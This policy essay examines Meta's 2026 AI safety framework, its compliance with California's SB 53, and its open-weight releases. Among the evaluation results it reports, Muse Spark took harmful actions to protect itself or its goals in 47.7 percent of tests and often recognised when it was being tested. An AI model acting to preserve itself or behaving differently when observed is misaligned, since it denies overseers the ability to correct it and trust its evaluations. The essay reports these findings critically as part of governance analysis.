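Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the 2025 framework on 7 April 2026, is the fullest public account of the company's internal rules. It starts from eight outcomes that Meta wants to prevent. Three involve cyberattacks or large-scale fraud, three involve chemical or biological weapons, and two involve people losing the ability to evaluate or monitor AI. Meta includes an outcome only if it is plausible and catastrophic, could not happen today without general-purpose AI, and would be either immediate or impossible to put right.

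For each outcome, Meta describes threat scenarios. In one, a small group with low or moderate skills learns to carry out complex chemical or biological procedures. Meta then identifies the abilities that would let a model help and tests for them, generally before adding safeguards. The results determine a risk level.

| Risk level before safeguards | When it applies | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
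| **Moderate or lower** | The model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Releases the model |
| **High** | Releasing the model could substantially contribute to a scenario | Releases it only once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| **Critical** | Further development could itself contribute to a scenario, or release would uniquely enable one and no safeguard would work for the planned release | Restricts access to the weights; continues development only if the risk is within acceptable levels |

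"Substantially contribute" means that the model is a material factor in the outcome, while "uniquely enable" means that it is the essential one.

To rate a model's cybersecurity risk, Meta first gives it simple hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. If the model solves less than 75 percent in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. Otherwise Meta provisionally rates it high risk and won't release it until it has completed harder tests. Breaking into one realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm, for example, would confirm the high rating.

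After adding safeguards, Meta assesses the remaining risk and decides whether to release the model. The Chief AI Officer makes this decision with the Director of Alignment and Risk, whom he supervises. The board of directors has only general oversight. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) identifies the Chief AI Officer as Alexandr Wang, who also runs the laboratory that builds the models. Wang is responsible for catching up with Meta's rivals, and he also has the final say on whether a model is safe enough to release.

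Meta says it will run extra tests before publishing a model's weights. It will train the model further in dangerous subjects to estimate the most harm it could do, and test the safeguards against attackers who can retrain the model. OpenAI did much the same before releasing gpt-oss, and the final text of SB 1047 would have required similar testing. By 2026 Meta had voluntarily taken on the testing obligations that Sherman had called unrealistic, but not the liability.

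### From "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations"

In an earlier version of the framework, Meta promised to "stop development" if a model reached the critical risk level and the company couldn't reduce the risk. The 2026 version omits this promise. According to its change log, the response to critical risk changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the response to high risk changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

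The change appears to be a retreat, though a smaller one than the new labels suggest. Meta still says it will continue developing a critical-risk model only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower. If no safeguard can do that, Meta would have to stop, as it promised in Seoul. The framework's summary table is looser, allowing development when risks are "within acceptable levels" without defining "acceptable". It also requires security for critical-risk weights only as far as is "commercially practicable", a qualification that does not appear for high-risk models.

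Other changes made the framework stricter. Under the old version, a model generally had to uniquely enable a catastrophe to count as critical. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the cyber thresholds seemed very high. The main test is now whether a model would substantially contribute to a catastrophe, which more models will meet. Meta also added the risk of losing control of AI, named the people responsible for decisions and committed to publishing detailed reports on its models. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous". That is fair for most of the document, but the loss of a plain promise to stop still matters because employees and outsiders could have held Meta to it much more easily than to a judgment about acceptable risk.

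### What SB 53 adds to Meta's promises

Much of what Meta promises in its framework is also in SB 53, but the law sets deadlines, requires some reports to go to the government, and imposes penalties.

| Subject | Meta's own promise | SB 53's duty for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Publish a framework** | Yes, since the Seoul summit | Yes, covering ten required topics |
| **Follow it** | Yes, but Meta may revise it | Yes; a developer that departs from it breaks the law, and it must justify material changes within 30 days |
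| **Report on new models** | A preparedness report "in a timely manner" | A transparency report by the time of release |
| **Report incidents** | Critical incidents "as appropriate" | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| **Report risks from internal use** | A summary to authorities "as appropriate" | A summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule |
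| **Protect whistleblowers** | Protection from retaliation; an anonymous channel for catastrophic risks was in development in April 2026 | An anonymous internal channel, and protection for employees who go to the authorities |
| **Outside audits** | Promised in the White House accord | None |
| **Penalties** | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Under SB 53, if Meta promises to test an open model against hostile retraining and then skips the test, the Attorney General can seek a fine. Without the law, Meta would face only criticism. But a company can lower its legal risk by promising less. Meta's framework often uses phrases such as "as appropriate" and "where relevant", which would make a violation harder to prove. Even so, the version Meta published after the law took effect is more specific than the one before it.

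Under Meta's planned channel for internal complaints, every report of a violation of the framework would go to the internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer (Wang), and the Director of Alignment and Risk. An employee who thinks Wang approved a dangerous model would therefore be reporting the decision to Wang. SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees who take serious concerns of this kind to state or federal authorities instead.

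### Whether Meta has published what SB 53 requires

Meta almost certainly counts as a large developer. Its revenue far exceeds the threshold, and given how much it spends on AI, it has very probably trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The law has therefore applied to it since 1 January 2026.

Meta had a framework online when the law took effect, but for the first three months of the year it probably didn't cover every required topic. DLA Piper (2025) lists incident response and the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight as required topics. In April, according to its change log, Meta added incident response, loss of control and reporting on internal use, though the old text may have touched on some of these subjects.

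The change log may also violate SB 53, which requires a justification for a material change. The log describes the move from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" but gives no reason for it. Meta could argue that its public statement about making the framework more rigorous was sufficient justification, or that the change was not material, since the law does not define "material."

Meta launched its model Muse Spark on 8 April, a day after updating the framework. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, discloses that Meta rated the model high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Meta's post on launch day said that tests showed "strong safeguards" but did not mention the rating.

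If Muse Spark is a frontier model under SB 53, Meta, as a large developer, had to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments by the time it released the model. A first report on 28 April would have been late unless Meta had already published the required information elsewhere. But the law may not have covered the model. Meta explains in the report that it applied its framework because of Muse Spark's abilities, not the amount of compute used. If training took fewer than 10^26 operations, Meta missed no deadline in SB 53 and was late only by the looser standard of its own promise to report in a timely manner.

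The report's content goes well beyond the minimum in SB 53. It runs to more than 150 pages, compares Muse Spark with rival models and includes results that embarrass Meta. In tests of whether a model would take harmful actions to protect itself or its goals, Muse Spark did so 47.7 percent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never did. In its framework, Meta gives 50 percent as an example of the highest rate it would accept. Meta published that limit the day before the launch, so it probably already knew the model would pass.

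Outsiders can't see the rest of Meta's compliance because incident reports and summaries of internal risks go to the state confidentially. The Attorney General appears to have made no public finding on whether Meta has complied with the law.

### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, gave Meta a D in its AI Safety Index in both July and December 2025. Anthropic had the best grade both times, a C+. SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed only risk management and gave Meta 22 percent in July 2025, below Anthropic and OpenAI but slightly above Google DeepMind. Both organisations found Meta's practices weak, but the Future of Life Institute rated Google DeepMind above Meta.

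The Institute's grade is poor evidence for the inconsistency charge because it is partly based on Meta's lobbying. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), one component of the index, covers Meta's opposition to SB 1047 and its support for federal preemption of state AI laws, so a critic who cites both the lobbying and the low grade counts some of the lobbying twice. Both sets of grades also predate the 2026 framework and the Muse Spark report, which may have improved Meta's standing on transparency.

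The outside evidence from 2026 is narrower. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. A model that behaves well because it notices a test may behave worse in ordinary use. Meta's follow-up found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities. AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* gave Meta's public summary of the model's training data a C and a D+, but those grades are for openness about data, not safety.

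### Which models Meta releases openly

In 2024 Meta published the weights of its best model. Two years later it keeps its best models private and releases weaker ones.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers | August | Open, under a standard permissive licence |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September | Closed at launch; Meta wouldn't say whether it would release them |
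| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | October | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open | October | Open, under Meta's own licence |

Muse Spark Open is far larger than Muse Glimmer, the model covered in *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that people can run Muse Spark Open at home on two Apple desktop computers. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) agreed that it was the strongest American open model by some distance, though behind the best Chinese ones. He placed the closed Muse Wonder models close to the best from OpenAI and Google.

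Startups can use Muse Spark Open in their products, and few would need the separate licence required of companies making more than $20 million a month. Users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy and display the words "Built with Muse". Lambert warned that the terms make it legally unclear whether users can train other models on Muse Spark Open's outputs.

SB 1047 would probably not have covered this model. Only 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters are active for any one token, and training compute depends mainly on the active ones. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the training data needed to reach the threshold would be:

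10^26 ÷ (6 × 42 × 10^9) ≈ 4 × 10^14 tokens

That is 400 trillion tokens, about 25 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta could probably have released the leading American open model of 2026 even if Newsom had signed the bill. This estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, but that would have to add an enormous amount of compute to change the conclusion.

This weakens Meta's 2024 argument that the bill would discourage open releases, though nobody could have known then how efficient models would become. Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark and Muse Wonder closed weakens the argument further. No state law held developers responsible for modified copies when Meta made that decision, so it had other reasons. They may have been commercial, since a company can charge for access to a closed model. Zuckerberg had also written in July 2025 that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose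 to open source, so safety may have been a reason too.

The change does not show that Meta was wrong about liability in 2024, because a rule can be unfair to open developers even if one of them later closes its best models. Meta's new policy reduces the harm such a rule would do to Meta, which keeps control of its closed models. It also undercuts any claim that keeping the most powerful weights private harms startups and researchers unacceptably, since Meta now withholds such weights voluntarily.

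Muse Spark Open also tests Meta's safety promises. When Meta assessed the original Muse Spark, it did not test what would happen if someone retrained the model to do harm, because users would not have the weights. To reduce chemical and biological risk, it relied on refusals and on monitoring for suspicious patterns of use. That monitoring doesn't work when people run the model on their own computers, and a little further training can remove refusals, as it did with Llama 2.

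Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with additional safety training. If so, it is probably at least as capable as the model Meta rated high risk before safeguards. Meta says the open model met the thresholds for release under a newer Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The company published detailed results alongside the weights and promised a full evaluation report "soon". To justify the release by the standard Meta set in April, the results would have to show that the model stays safe after someone retrains it to cause harm.

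Meta could also defend the release by arguing that others had already released similar models. Its April report compared Muse Spark with an unnamed open model on the practical obstacles to an attack. The open model scored higher on biological threats, 56.3 to 50.0, and lower on chemical ones, 53.3 to 66.7. The two tied on carrying out an attack. The added danger from releasing Muse Spark Open may therefore be small, particularly since stronger Chinese models were already public. But the test in Meta's own framework is whether a model would substantially contribute to a catastrophe, and the availability of similar models is not enough to rule that out.

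### Testing the charge of inconsistency

Meta has repeatedly committed to preventing catastrophic harm from its models: in 2023, at Seoul, in both versions of its framework, and in the White House accord. Critics still have to show that the laws required the same things, that Meta opposed those laws, and that a company sincere about its promises would have supported them.

SB 53 requires very nearly what Meta had promised. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the modest state proposals that "mirror industrial practice" had become law, while the more ambitious ones had not. The core of SB 1047 also overlapped with Meta's promises. The bill would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and Meta had agreed at the Seoul summit not to deploy models with intolerable risks. But under the Seoul commitments Meta sets the threshold and judges its own models, while SB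 1047 would have left the final judgment to a court and made Meta responsible for many modified copies of its models.

Meta's opposition also varied from bill to bill. It fought SB 1047 openly, but on SB 53 the public opposition came only from its trade groups. On the RAISE Act, the Future of Life Institute says Meta worked against the bill through "affiliated groups", including Tech:NYC, a New York industry association. Meta's opposition was therefore clearest on SB 1047, but SB 53 overlaps most with its promises, so no single bill supports the charge well on both points.

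A company can favour safety and oppose a particular safety law, and the charge against Meta is weakest where it assumes otherwise. A company might test its models carefully but still think that a bill defines harm badly or punishes open release. Mozilla supported the aims of SB 1047 but opposed the bill, and few people would accuse it of insincerity about safety.

A company can also have honest reasons to prefer voluntary rules. It can correct them in weeks as the science of testing improves, while a legislature may take years to fix a statute. But a voluntary promise is weakest when keeping it would be expensive, as it would be if Meta found that a model it had spent a billion dollars on was too dangerous to release. Meta's framework lets the executives who built the model revise the rules, and by April 2026 they had already replaced the word "Stop". SB 53 would also let them revise the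 framework, but they would have to publish the change and justify it.

Meta's preference for federal rules could explain its opposition to state laws without any inconsistency. But if that were its main reason, we would expect it to push for a binding federal safety standard as hard as it opposes state ones. So far its most prominent federal proposal is the accord, which is voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House has been considering giving the accord legal force. If the White House does so, Meta's response will be much better evidence of what it wants than its complaints about a patchwork of state laws.

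The best defence of Meta is that it has been fairly consistent. It objected to particular provisions of SB 1047 and accepted SB 53, which left most of them out. Since then it has published a detailed framework, reported its own model's high risk rating and backed outside audits. The facts that count most against this defence are that Meta refused to sign even the safety chapter of the EU code, dropped its plain promise to stop development, and apparently reported late on Muse Spark.

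The critics' strongest argument is that Meta accepts safety rules as long as it can write, interpret and change them itself. This would explain why Zuckerberg promoted voluntary audits after the industry had fought mandatory ones, why Meta welcomed SB 53, which lets a company design its own precautions, and why it refused the EU code, whose terms it did not control. But the argument doesn't fully explain Meta's conduct. Several of its trade groups publicly fought SB 53 and Meta did not, though the law exposes it to fines if it breaks its own rules. The critics' argument also rests partly on Meta's silence about the Paris Call, which Google did not sign either.
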